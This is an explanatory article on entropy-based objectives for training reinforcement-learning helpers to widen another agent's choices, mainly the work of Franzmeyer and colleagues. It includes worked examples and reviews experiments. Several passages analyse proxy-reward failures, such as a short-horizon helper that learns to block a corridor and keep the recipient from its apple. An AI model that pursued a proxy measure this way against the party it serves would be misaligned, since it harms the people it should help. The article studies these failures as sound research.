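# Entropy-based objectives for altruistic and empowering reinforcement learning agents

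## What do entropy and mutual information measure in an agent's behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn a high numerical reward. Designers usually write the reward for a particular task, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for hitting a wall. There is no obvious way to do this when the task is to help someone else and the agent hasn't been told what they want. Several research groups have therefore tried rewarding the agent for general features of the other party's situation, such as the variety of places the other party can reach or how much control their actions have over what happens next. They measure these features using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, and nearly all the measures are entropies, or sums and differences of entropies.

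A person walks down a corridor towards a closed door, and a robot stands beside the switch that opens it. The robot does not know whether the person wants to go through. Opening the door helps if they do and usually does little harm if they don't. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) gives opening a door for others as an example of altruism. From here on, the agent in training is the *helper*, and the agent or person it should assist is the *recipient*. Papers in the field also call the helper the "altruistic agent", "assistant" or "robot", and the recipient the "leader", "human" or "user".

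The more established approach is goal inference, in which the helper watches the recipient, estimates what it wants, and helps with that. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this into a game between a human and a robot who share a reward that only the human knows. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate reward and updates it as the human acts. Researchers now call such games assistance games. Goal-free help, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) calls "goal-agnostic assistance", skips the estimate. For example, the helper opens a door because an open door leaves the recipient able to do more, whatever it wants. This avoids a hard inference problem, but it also ignores evidence such as where the recipient is heading, so the helper cannot distinguish a useful door from one the recipient will never use.

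### Two agents in one environment

A grid world that Franzmeyer and colleagues built can illustrate entropy and mutual information. The recipient starts to the left of a door and the helper to the right. An apple lies on the helper's side, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch.

The *state*, s, is a full description of the environment at one moment. Here it consists of both agents' positions and whether the door is open. An *action*, a, is what an agent does in one time step, which here is moving to a neighbouring cell or staying put. An agent's *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability that it picks each action in each state. The *transition probability*, P(s'|s, a_helper, a_recipient), is the probability that the next state is s', given the current state and both agents' actions. If every move succeeds, one next state has probability 1. On a slippery floor, the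 probability is split among several. The *reward* is the number an agent receives at each step. The recipient gets a reward of 1 for the apple, and the environment gives the helper none.

Two more quantities determine how far ahead an agent looks. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, an apple ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of an apple now. The *horizon*, n, is the number of future steps a measure covers. A one-step measure of the recipient's options has the same value whether a door three cells away is open or shut.

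Authors differ on how the recipient fits into this scheme. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human as a second decision-maker, who may choose actions in order to teach the robot. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, include the human's behaviour in the transition function, so the helper faces an ordinary single-agent problem. This second approach is simpler and doesn't require knowing the human's policy.

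Many of the arguments do need some assumption about how the recipient behaves, and the usual one is that it is *Boltzmann-rational*: it chooses better actions with higher probability, but not always the best one. In symbols,

π(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a)),

where Q(s,a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a, and β sets how strictly it follows value. Take two actions worth 1 and 0. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. At β = 1 it picks the better action 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

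Goal inference inverts this formula. When the helper sees an action, it raises the probability of every goal for which that action would have been a good choice. The inference fails if people do not choose in this noisily rational way, or if the true goal is not among the candidates. Du and colleagues illustrate this failure with a robot that controls several doors and prepares the way to B for a person who wants C. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, add that such a robot acts only once its belief has settled on one goal, which can happen too late to be useful when there are many possible goals.

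A helper can fail to infer a person's goal even when the person acts perfectly rationally. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build one of two shapes, X or Y, out of blocks. The best next move for X is a block at the side, while for Y a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. A rational builder of X always plays the side and a rational builder of Y does so half the time, so seeing a block at the side can at most double the odds on X. If the person wants X but the robot started with less than one-third belief in it, the robot will still favour Y and finish the wrong shape, whatever the person does. The paper's remedy is to let the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to be informative. Goal inference also works beyond toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant that helps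 a person construct buildings in the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan beforehand. The case for goal-free help is therefore strongest where goals are many, hard to list or slow to become clear.

### Entropy in bits

The *entropy* of a variable X measures how unpredictable it is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

The term log₂(1/p(x)) is large for improbable values, and some authors call it the surprise of x. Entropy is the average surprise. Suppose the recipient stands at an open door and a moment later is equally likely to be in any of four spots, two on each side. Each spot has a surprise of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the entropy of the recipient's position is 2 bits. If the door is shut and the recipient is equally likely to be in either of the two spots on the near side, the entropy is 1 bit. If the recipient can only stay where it is, the entropy is zero. The entropy of n equally likely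 values is log₂ n bits, which is the maximum for any distribution over n values.

For a given number of possible outcomes, entropy is lower when their probabilities are unequal. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, works through a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. Eight evenly matched horses would give 3 bits of entropy, but this race gives 2, the same as four evenly matched horses. Entropy as a measure of the recipient's options therefore gives little weight to rare outcomes, such as a spot that the recipient could reach but almost never visits.

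The same sum over an agent's policy gives its *action entropy*. The Boltzmann-rational chooser described earlier, with actions worth 1 and 0, has an action entropy of 1 bit at β = 0, 0.84 bits at β = 1 and about 0.06 bits at β = 5. Its options are the same in all three cases; only its decisiveness changes. Low action entropy can therefore mean that an agent has few options or that it strongly favours one of them, and an observer cannot tell which from the entropy alone.

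### Two variables and the chain rule

To bring in the helper, let it toss a fair coin at each step to decide whether to hold the door. Write A for the helper's action and S' for the recipient's position afterwards. With the door open the recipient's position has 2 bits of entropy and with the door shut it has 1. The *conditional entropy* H(S'|A), the unpredictability left in S' once A is known, is the average of these:

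H(S'|A) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits.

Franzmeyer and colleagues build entropic choice, their main measure of the recipient's options, from a conditional entropy of this kind.

For someone who does not see the coin, each near spot has probability 3/8 and each far spot 1/8, so H(S') is about 1.81 bits. Knowing A lowers the uncertainty to 1.5 bits on average, although learning that the door is open raises it to 2 bits. In general, learning a particular value of one variable can increase the uncertainty about another, but knowing the variable never increases it on average.

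The *joint entropy* H(S',A) treats the pair as a single variable. There are six possible pairs: open with each of four spots, at probability 1/8, and shut with each of two, at probability 1/4. The sum is 4 × ⅛ × 3 + 2 × ¼ × 2 = 2.5 bits. That is exactly the helper's own action entropy, 1 bit for a fair coin, plus the conditional entropy of 1.5 bits. The agreement is no accident. The probability of a pair is a product,

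p(s',a) = p(a) p(s'|a),

and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log₂(1/p(s',a)) = log₂(1/p(a)) + log₂(1/p(s'|a)).

Averaging both sides over all pairs gives the *chain rule*:

H(S',A) = H(A) + H(S'|A).

### Mutual information

*Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty just described, the amount that knowing the action tells about the resulting state:

I(A;S') = H(S') − H(S'|A).

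For the coin-tossing helper it is 1.81 − 1.5, or about 0.31 bits. By the chain rule, H(S'|A) equals H(S',A) − H(A), and putting that into the definition gives

I(A;S') = H(A) + H(S') − H(S',A).

This form treats A and S' alike, so each gives the same amount of information about the other, and I(A;S') also equals H(A) − H(A|S'). Kiefer (2025) interprets both differences in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, using observations where others use states. Maximising H(S') − H(S'|A) means seeking varied outcomes while keeping them controllable. Maximising H(A) − H(A|S') means varying one's actions while keeping each reliably tied to its result. Empowerment, which much of this literature studies, is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can achieve.

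The result depends heavily on whose actions A stands for. The 0.31 bits measure how much the *helper's* actions determine where the recipient goes, and a robot that pushed people around would score higher. A helper concerned with the recipient's control has to use the recipient's actions instead. Suppose, then, that A is the recipient's action, the door stays open, and the recipient aims for each of the four spots equally often. Depending on the floor, the recipient may or may not reach the spot they aim for.

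| Where the recipient lands | Recipient's action entropy H(A) | State entropy H(S') | Transition noise, H(S') given A | Joint entropy H(S',A) | Mutual information I(A;S') |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the spot it aimed for | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| On the side it aimed for, at a random spot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| On any of the four spots at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

State entropy is 2 bits in every row, so by itself it cannot distinguish a person who walks where they like from one who slides about on ice. The conditional entropy H(S'|A) distinguishes them because it measures only the *transition noise*, the part of the next state's unpredictability that the actions do not explain.

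Joint entropy is subtracted in the three-term formula for mutual information. With action entropy and state entropy held fixed, the table shows joint entropy rising from 2 to 4 bits as control falls from 2 to 0. A helper rewarded for the joint entropy of the recipient's actions and states would therefore ice the floor, while one rewarded for their mutual information would grit it. Both quantities are plausible measures of how rich a recipient's possibilities are, and researchers have proposed objectives of both kinds.

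### Entropy as an addition to a reward

Researchers used entropy terms in reinforcement learning well before anyone used them to define help. A learning agent may settle too early on the first tolerable behaviour it finds. To counter this, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the entropy of the agent's policy to the objective, a method it credits to Williams and Peng in 1991. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* makes the entropy term a permanent part of the goal. As *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) sets out, the agent maximises expected reward plus α times its action entropy, where α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward.

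The entropy bonus changes which policy is optimal. When an agent can see the whole state, some policy with no randomness is always optimal for reward alone. With the bonus, the best policy for a single decision follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α, where entropy is measured in natural units instead of bits. Goal inference uses the same formula to describe imperfect people, but here it is exactly optimal for an agent that values variety for its own sake.

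Whether an entropy bonus helps depends on the task. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, find that it improves exploration and robustness but can mislead learning in control problems that need precise, nearly deterministic actions. *TRE* (2026) reports that a mild bonus in language model training improved results when answers had to be short. It also reports that the bonus cancelled the benefit of allowing longer answers, because it shifts probability to a vast number of invalid next words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes strong results both with and without such a bonus.

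All of this work keeps a task reward and uses the entropy of the learner's own actions. If the entropy bonus is badly chosen, the task reward still directs the agent towards the task. A goal-free helper lacks this safeguard because entropy terms make up most or all of its objective, so it can earn a bonus for acting randomly without helping the recipient.

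## How can a helper reward another agent's options without rewarding its own randomness?

Franzmeyer and colleagues (ICLR 2022) train the helper to increase the number of states that the recipient can reach. They call this number the recipient's *choice*, and they also use the word for two entropies that serve as proxies for it. At each step, the helper's reward is an estimate of the recipient's choice in the current state, and the helper learns the policy that maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards. The main obstacle is that the helper shares an environment with the recipient, so its own movements also make future states more varied.

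### Three measures of choice

Suppose a corridor has four cells in a row, with a door between the second and third. The recipient starts in the second cell. At each step it tries to move left with probability ¼, right with probability ¼, and otherwise stays put. If a wall or a shut door blocks its move, it stays where it is.

*Discrete choice* is the number of states the recipient can reach within n steps. For n = 2, it is four if the door is open and two if it is shut. Formally, it is the number of values that S_n, the state after n steps, takes with positive probability. (Any state the recipient can reach within n steps is also a possible state after exactly n steps, because the recipient can always wait.) Discrete choice is easy to interpret, but a program cannot list every reachable state in a large or continuous environment. Discrete choice also gives equal weight to a cell the recipient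 reaches once in a thousand tries and one it reaches half the time.

*Entropic choice* is the entropy of S_n, given the current state s:

EC_n(s) = Σ P(S_n = s'|s) log₂(1/P(S_n = s'|s)).

After two steps with the door open, the recipient is in the four cells with probabilities 5/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, and the entropy is 1.81 bits. With the door shut, the probabilities are 6/16 and 10/16, and the entropy is 0.95 bits.

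Entropic choice is at most the logarithm of discrete choice, and the two are equal only when every reachable state is equally likely. This follows from the upper limit of log₂ n bits on the entropy of a variable with n possible values. Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, proves this limit from the fact that a logarithm curves downwards, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p(x)), and the average of 1/p(x) is Σ p(x) × 1/p(x), which equals n because each possible value adds 1. The 1.81 bits above correspond to about 3.5 equally likely cells, slightly fewer than the four the recipient can reach.

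*Immediate choice* simplifies further by setting n = 1 and assuming that each action leads to its own distinct next state. The probability of each next state is then the probability of the action that produces it, so the entropy of the next state equals the recipient's action entropy. Computing it requires only the recipient's action probabilities, not a model of the environment.

| Door | Steps ahead | Discrete choice | Entropic choice (bits) | Recipient's action entropy (bits) |
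|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Open | 2 | 4 | 1.81 | 1.5 |
| Shut | 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| Shut | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.5 |

When the door is open, each action in the second cell leads to a different next state, as immediate choice assumes, so the one-step entropy equals the action entropy. When the door is shut, waiting and pushing at it both leave the recipient where it was. The action entropy stays at 1.5 bits, but the entropy of the next state falls to 0.81 bits. A helper rewarded for immediate choice would therefore have no reason to open the door for this recipient. If the recipient had learned not to push at shut doors, it would choose between only two actions there, and its action entropy would be at most 1 bit. An obstacle therefore affects immediate choice only if the recipient changes its behaviour in response.

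Franzmeyer and colleagues compared the three measures in a grid where the recipient was alone and moved at random. All three were higher in open areas than near walls, and lowest in a dead end. Immediate choice depended more on the nearest cells. This is a favourable case for the measures, because a random walker has no preferences and only the walls can limit where it goes.

In other cases the recipient's preferences matter a great deal, because all three measures depend on the policy it actually follows. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the recipient is Boltzmann-rational, so it takes every action with some probability and has some chance of ending up in any state it could reach. If it instead always took its best action, and every move succeeded, it would have only one possible state after n steps, however many others it could have reached.

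Entropic choice can be misleading even for a Boltzmann-rational recipient, if the recipient is decisive enough. Suppose there is an apple in the fourth cell and the recipient goes after it nearly every time. With the door open, the recipient soon stands beside the apple, and its entropic choice is close to zero. With the door shut, no action is worth more than any other, so it moves randomly between two cells and its entropic choice is about 1 bit. A helper rewarded for entropic choice would therefore keep the door shut. Discrete choice avoids this problem because it is still four with the door open and two with it shut.

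### Why plain state entropy rewards a wandering helper

So far the state has been the recipient's position alone. Once the helper enters the environment, the state includes the helper's position as well. Write R for the recipient's position after n steps and M for the helper's. By the chain rule,

H(R,M) = H(M) + H(R|M).

H(M) measures the spread of the helper's own position, which is unrelated to the recipient's options. Doubling the number of places the helper might be adds one bit to the total, the same as doubling the number of places the recipient might be.

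For large n, the random walk described above leaves the recipient almost equally likely to be in any corridor cell it can reach, so we treat these probabilities as equal. The helper, in a separate room, can either stay on the switch that keeps the door open or leave it and wander. If it stays, the recipient is in one of four cells and the state has 2 bits of entropy. If it wanders, the door shuts and the recipient is in one of two cells, but the helper is equally likely to be in any of eight positions. This gives 8 × 2 = 16 equally likely states, or 4 bits. A helper rewarded for state entropy therefore wanders, even though this halves the number of cells the recipient can reach.

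A larger room makes the problem worse. If the helper can move among 64 positions, it could gain 6 bits from its own movement, while the door adds only one bit.

### Conditioning on the helper's actions

Franzmeyer and colleagues solve this by measuring the entropy that remains once the helper's actions are known. Let A_helper be the whole sequence of actions that the helper takes over the n steps. The objective is

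H(S_n|A_helper),

with the current state and the recipient's policy taken as given. Rearranging the chain rule, in the conditional version that Galvin also states, gives the decomposition

H(S_n|A_helper) = H(S_n,A_helper) − H(A_helper).

The objective is the joint entropy of states and helper actions minus the helper's action entropy. Suppose the wandering helper has eight equally likely action sequences, each ending in a different position. Its action entropy is then 3 bits. The table adds a variant in which someone has wedged the door open, so the helper can wander without shutting it.

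| Helper's behaviour | Cells open to the recipient | State entropy | Joint entropy of states and helper actions | Helper's action entropy | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the switch | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wanders, door shut | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Wanders, door wedged open | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

State entropy and joint entropy are both higher when the helper wanders with the door shut (4 bits) than when it holds the switch (2 bits). Conditional entropy reverses the order, with 2 bits for holding the switch and 1 bit for wandering. These values equal the entropy of the recipient's position in each case, because conditional entropy excludes the helper's contribution.

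The subtraction in the decomposition removes the helper's 3 bits, which the joint entropy already includes, so it doesn't penalise the helper for behaving randomly. With the door wedged open, a wandering helper scores 5 − 3 = 2 bits, the same as if it stood still. A real penalty would subtract the action entropy a second time, giving a score of −1, and would discourage unpredictable movement even where it harmed nobody. The cancellation is also exact when several action sequences lead to the same place. If 32 equally likely sequences led to the same eight positions, the helper's action entropy would be 5 bits and the joint entropy 6, so the difference would still be 1.

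The helper's randomness adds nothing to its score directly, but it can lower the score when it affects the recipient. The objective is an average over the helper's action sequences, so the coin-tossing helper described earlier scores 1.5 bits, while one that always holds the door scores 2. As long as the helper chooses its actions without watching the recipient, no random mixture can score higher than the best single sequence. If several sequences are equally good, choosing among them at random doesn't lower the score.

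Maximising H(R), the entropy of the recipient's position, gives the same answer in the door example, 2 bits against 1. But the designer must then specify which parts of the state belong to the recipient, which is easy in a grid but harder when the state is a camera image. This objective also rewards the helper's own randomness when that randomness moves the recipient. Suppose the helper puts the recipient on a trolley and wheels it to one of the four cells at random. The recipient's position has 2 bits of entropy, as many as with the open door, but the recipient had no say in where it went, and the entropy of its position given the helper's actions is zero.

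The definition of mutual information gives the same result in another form:

H(S_n|A_helper) = H(S_n) − I(A_helper;S_n).

The objective is the total variety of future states minus the part that the helper's actions account for. In the trolley example, the helper's actions account for all of the variety, so the objective is zero. The objective still includes randomness that neither agent causes, such as randomness from a slippery floor.

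### Helpers that react to the recipient

In the examples so far, the helper chose its actions without watching the recipient. Much practical help depends on watching the recipient, and in those cases the conditional objective can subtract too much.

In one example, a hall has a door on the left and a door on the right, with two cells behind each. The recipient first walks up to one of the doors, each with probability ½. If that door opens, the recipient enters one of the two cells behind it, again with equal probability. If not, it stays at the door. The helper can open one door, and it can wait to see which way the recipient goes.

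If the helper opens neither door, the recipient ends up in one of two places, so its position has 1 bit of entropy. If the helper always opens the left door, the recipient ends up in either of the left-hand cells with probability ¼ each, or stuck at the right door with probability ½, which gives 1.5 bits. The most useful helper opens whichever door the recipient has walked up to, so the recipient can end up in any of the four cells, which gives 2 bits. But knowing which door this helper opened is enough to tell which way the recipient went, and only 1 bit of uncertainty is left. Under the conditional objective, the most useful helper therefore scores the same as the one that opens neither door, and lower than the one that always opens the left door.

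Information theorists have a quantity that avoids this. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, describe *causal conditioning*, in which each element of one sequence is conditioned only on what has happened so far. Applied here, with R_i for the recipient's position at step i and A_i for the helper's action, the measure is

H(R_1|A_1) + H(R_2|A_1,A_2,R_1) + … ,

and so on to step n. The ordinary conditional entropy of the recipient's path uses the helper's later actions as well. Because extra conditioning never increases entropy, the causal version is always at least as large.

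For the attentive helper, the first action is to wait, which reveals nothing, so the recipient's choice of door contributes its full bit. Its choice between the two cells behind the open door contributes another, for a total of 2 bits. The helpers that ignore the recipient keep their scores of 1 and 1.5, and the attentive helper now comes first. (Causal conditioning applies to the whole path, while entropic choice applies to the final state. In this example the final cell identifies the path, so the numbers are comparable.)

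A conservation law that Tsur and colleagues attribute to the information theorist James Massey explains the missing bit. Under this law, the mutual information between two sequences is the sum of two directed parts, one for each direction of influence. The attentive helper and the recipient share 1 bit of mutual information, all of it running from the recipient to the helper. The conditional objective subtracts this bit as though the helper had caused it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that directed information is particularly useful in systems with feedback, such as an agent and its environment. When influence runs in only one direction, directed and mutual information are equal, so the two kinds of conditioning agree for a helper that ignores the recipient.

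### Estimating choice from observation

To use any of this as a reward, the helper needs the probabilities of the recipient's future states. In small environments Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate them from observation. The helper watches how the state changes from one step to the next and records the frequencies in a *transition matrix*, T. Each row stands for a current state and each column for a next state, and each entry is the estimated probability of that move. For the corridor with the door open, the matrix is

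| From | To cell 1 | To cell 2 | To cell 3 | To cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | ¾ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Cell 4 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¾ |

The second row gives the probabilities one step after the recipient is in cell 2. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities two steps ahead, and the second row of T² is 5/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, the values used earlier. In general, the row of Tⁿ for the current state is the distribution of S_n. Discrete choice is the number of non-zero entries in that row, and entropic choice is its entropy.

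The matrix reflects the recipient's habits as well as the layout of the corridor. If the recipient has never walked through the open door while the helper was watching, the matrix has a zero there, and the helper sees no benefit in opening it. Repeated multiplication also assumes that the recipient's next move depends only on the current state, so someone walking steadily from one end of the corridor to the other is much more predictable than the matrix implies.

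The recipient's future also depends on what the helper does during the n steps. Estimating the full conditional objective would mean considering every sequence of helper actions, and a helper with five actions has 5ⁿ such sequences. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead assume that the helper stays still for all n steps, so it needs only one matrix for each of its positions. The matrix above applies when the helper is on the switch, and when it is anywhere else, the probability of passing between cells 2 and 3 is zero.

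This shortcut replaces the average over action sequences with the entropy for one sequence, "stay, stay, stay". A helper that does not move has no action entropy to cancel, and its actions carry no information about which way the recipient went. The estimate therefore avoids the problem of the attentive helper, but it is no longer the quantity the formula defines.

The helper can still learn to walk to the switch. When the helper is two steps away, the other agent's choice is estimated as if the door will stay shut, because the estimate assumes the helper will never reach the switch. But reinforcement learning maximises the sum of future rewards, and rewards are higher in states where the helper stands on the switch, so the learning algorithm does part of the planning that the estimate leaves out.

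The discrete-choice estimate counts the cells the recipient can reach while the helper is frozen, so it misses help that requires the helper to move. Suppose there are three rooms in a row, each with two cells, with a door between neighbouring rooms and a separate switch for each door. The helper could let the recipient through the first door, then walk to the other switch and let it through the second, giving it access to all six cells. But once the recipient is in the middle room, the estimate is four cells whether the helper is frozen on the first switch or the second, and it falls to two while the helper walks between them, because both doors are shut. A helper trained on this estimate would stay on the first switch, and the recipient would never reach the last room.

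The assumption can also distort the estimated effect of the helper's current position. A helper standing in a narrow passage counts as a permanent obstacle, even if it is about to step aside. A helper about to leave the switch is rewarded as if it will hold the door open for all n steps, though its reward falls as soon as it leaves.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use a similar simplification in a method based on empowerment. Their altruistic agent assumes that every other agent's action is zero and picks the action that most increases another agent's empowerment in the next state. When they compute an agent's empowerment, they treat the other agents' actions as noise, which reduces how much the agent can influence its own future. A helper's unpredictable movement can therefore lower the recipient's score, whereas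 Franzmeyer and colleagues' conditional entropy would cancel out that unpredictability.

Transition matrices become impractical as environments grow. A grid with 100 cells for the recipient needs a matrix of 10,000 entries for each position of the helper, and a continuous environment has no finite list of states. For such cases, Franzmeyer and colleagues use immediate choice, which the helper can estimate by learning to predict the recipient's actions and taking the entropy of the predicted probabilities. In their foraging experiment, they instead computed immediate choice directly from the recipient's policy, which is possible when the recipient is a program but not when it is a person.

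## Did agents trained to widen another's choice help it?

Agents trained to widen another agent's choice mostly helped it, in small simulated environments where the recipient was a program. In experiments from 2021 and 2022, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained helpers in two grid worlds, a foraging game, and a game of tag, and added a smaller experiment on sharing resources. Except in the resource-sharing experiment, the recipient first learned its own task. The researchers then froze its policy and trained a helper from scratch, with the recipient's estimated choice as the reward. They judged the helper by how well the recipient did at its task, which was not part of the helper's reward.

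The main comparison was with a *supervised* helper, which receives the recipient's own task reward and so learns directly from what the recipient wants. A random helper served as the lower baseline.

### Holding a door and keeping out of the way

In the first grid, the one with the door, the switch and the apple, the recipient can reach the apple only if the helper stands on the switch. In the second grid, the dead-end scenario, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow passage. The recipient needs no help there, and the helper can only do harm, by blocking the passage.

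Franzmeyer and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. They counted a run as a success if the recipient got the apple. In the door grid, helpers with longer horizons and the higher discount factor walked to the switch and stayed on it. Helpers with short horizons and the lower discount factor did nothing purposeful, and the recipient never got through the door.

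Both settings matter because the benefit of opening the door comes later. The door doesn't affect a one-step measure until the recipient is right next to it, and heavy discounting leaves the helper little reason to walk to the switch. With a discount factor of 0.7, a reward five steps away keeps about 17% of its value, compared with 0.001% at 0.1.

In the dead-end grid, helpers with a long horizon and a high discount factor moved to a distant cell and left the passage clear. Helpers with a short horizon and a high discount factor stood at the entrance to the passage and kept the recipient away from its apple.

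Agents behaved the same way in these grids whether they were trained on discrete choice or entropic choice. The two measures can differ when the recipient is very decisive, as in the earlier example where entropic choice is higher with the door shut. Since the behaviour was the same here, we can learn little about such recipients from these runs.

The researchers also ran AvE, the empowerment-based method of Du and colleagues, in both grids. The AvE agent opened the door only at a horizon of 3 and left the passage clear only at a horizon of 1, so no single horizon worked in both. This is weak evidence against AvE in general, because it comes from two tiny grids and the researchers had a competing method.

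### Why the helper blocked the corridor

The same failure occurs in a small example. Suppose a room has 12 cells in three rows of four, and a three-cell corridor leads off the middle of one short side. The apple is in the last corridor cell. The recipient stands in the room, just in front of the corridor, and can move in four directions or stay put. The helper can either block the corridor by standing in its first cell or wait in a far corner of the room.

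With a horizon of 1, the recipient's discrete choice in front of the open corridor is 5. If the recipient walks in, the number falls to 3 in each of the first two corridor cells and to 2 at the end, where it stays with the apple. If the helper blocks the corridor, the recipient remains outside with 4 options at every step. The helper's total reward for standing aside is therefore

5 + 3γ + 3γ² + 2γ³ + 2γ⁴ + … ,

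and for blocking it is 4 + 4γ + 4γ² + … .

With a horizon of 12, the recipient can walk back out of the corridor and reach any free cell in the room, so entering the corridor doesn't reduce its choice. Its choice is 14 at every step if the helper waits in the corner (15 cells minus the one the helper occupies) and 12 if the helper blocks the corridor.

| Horizon | Discount factor | Total reward for blocking | Total reward for standing aside |
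|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 40.0 | 46.7 |

Blocking is the better policy only with the short horizon and the high discount factor, the combination that failed in the experiment. At a discount factor of 0.1, the helper gives little weight to the steps the recipient will spend in the corridor, and standing in the way gives up one option now. With a horizon of 1, blocking becomes better once the discount factor exceeds about 0.45. A helper that gives more weight to the recipient's future is then more obstructive because it measures the recipient's options too narrowly, looking only one step ahead at each moment.

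Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend a large horizon and a large discount factor, which worked in both grids. This remedy depends on the recipient being able to leave a restrictive state within the horizon. For example, a passenger who boards a long-distance train can go almost nowhere else for the next few hours. A helper whose horizon is shorter than the journey would have reason to keep the passenger on the platform, however much they wanted to travel.

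Choosing the horizon also requires some knowledge of the goal. The researchers could tell that a setting had failed because they knew where the apple was. If the passage had led to a trap, the same blocking behaviour would have protected the recipient, and the helper's reward would not have changed.

### Foraging with a partner

The next experiment used *level-based foraging*, a grid game in which two agents must stand next to an apple at the same time to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained two agents together on a shared reward for apples, then kept one as the recipient and replaced the other with an untrained helper.

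The helper's reward here was immediate choice, the entropy of the recipient's actions. Before training the helper, the researchers checked whether this measure distinguished a cooperative partner from a random one. It averaged 19.1% of its maximum with the random partner and 55.3% with the cooperative one. For an agent with five actions, that is equivalent to choosing among about 1.4 and 2.4 equally likely actions, respectively.

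This recipient's action entropy was higher with a good partner. A good partner could instead have lowered it by giving the recipient one obvious thing to do, such as walking to the apple where the partner was waiting. When helpers were then trained to raise the recipient's immediate choice, it collected nearly as many apples as it did with supervised helpers.

That is a strong result for a helper that receives no reward for apples, but its reward still contained information about them. The recipient had learned to forage alongside a cooperative partner, and its action probabilities depended on where its partner stood. The researchers computed immediate choice directly from this policy, so the helper's reward reflected the recipient's task. A helper watching a person would not have access to such a policy.

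Immediate choice also measures options only one step ahead, the same short horizon that led to the blocked corridor. Its success here suggests that the recipient still had enough options in good foraging positions. If the apples lay at the ends of corridors, the same reward could lead the helper to get in the recipient's way.

### Protecting a recipient from pursuers

In the third environment, a continuous version of tag, adversaries chase the recipient and helpers can get in the adversaries' way. The recipient had already learned to flee, and the adversaries had learned to pursue. Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded the helpers for the recipient's immediate choice, again computed from its policy, with a small penalty for leaving the playing area. They measured how often the adversaries caught the recipient per episode.

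The helpers trained on choice allowed fewer captures than no helpers, random helpers, or helpers that received only the boundary penalty. The last comparison tests whether keeping the helpers inside the playing area is enough to obstruct the pursuers by accident. The helpers trained on choice also allowed fewer captures than supervised helpers, which shared the recipient's penalty for being caught.

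This does not make choice a better objective than safety for a recipient that wants to be safe. A helper that had learned the best possible policy for preventing captures would, by definition, do at least as well at it as any other helper. The researchers' explanation is that the supervised helpers had less to learn from, because they received a signal only when a capture took place, while the recipient's action entropy gave feedback at every step.

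Tag also suits this measure unusually well. Suppose the recipient can flee in four directions. With no pursuers nearby, all four are equally good and its action entropy is 2 bits. If pursuers close off two directions, the entropy falls to 1 bit, and if only one escape route remains, it is close to zero. Low entropy in tag means danger, so a helper that raises entropy by driving off a pursuer benefits the recipient. In the corridor, the recipient also has only one good direction, but this is because the apple is there. Immediate choice is equally low in both cases, so a helper rewarded for it cannot distinguish a cornered recipient from one close to its goal.

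### Sharing resources

The smaller experiment on resource sharing had similar results. The failure rate was 0.336 with a random helper, 0.081 with a supervised one, and between 0.071 and 0.082 with helpers trained on the choice objectives. All these figures had large spreads, so the best choice objective's slight advantage over supervision is not good evidence that it helps more. The results also don't support ranking the choice objectives.

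### The untested subtraction

Franzmeyer and colleagues' objective subtracts the helper's action entropy, so the helper gains nothing from its own randomness. The grid, foraging and tag experiments don't show whether this subtraction makes a difference.

In foraging and tag, it has no effect on the reward. Both agents choose their actions at the same moment, on the basis of the current state. Once the state is known, the helper's action therefore carries no extra information about the recipient's:

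H(A_recipient|A_helper,s) = H(A_recipient|s).

If the recipient's action entropy is 1.5 bits and the helper's is 2 bits, their joint entropy is 3.5 bits. Subtracting the helper's 2 bits leaves the 1.5 bits that the researchers had already obtained from the recipient's policy.

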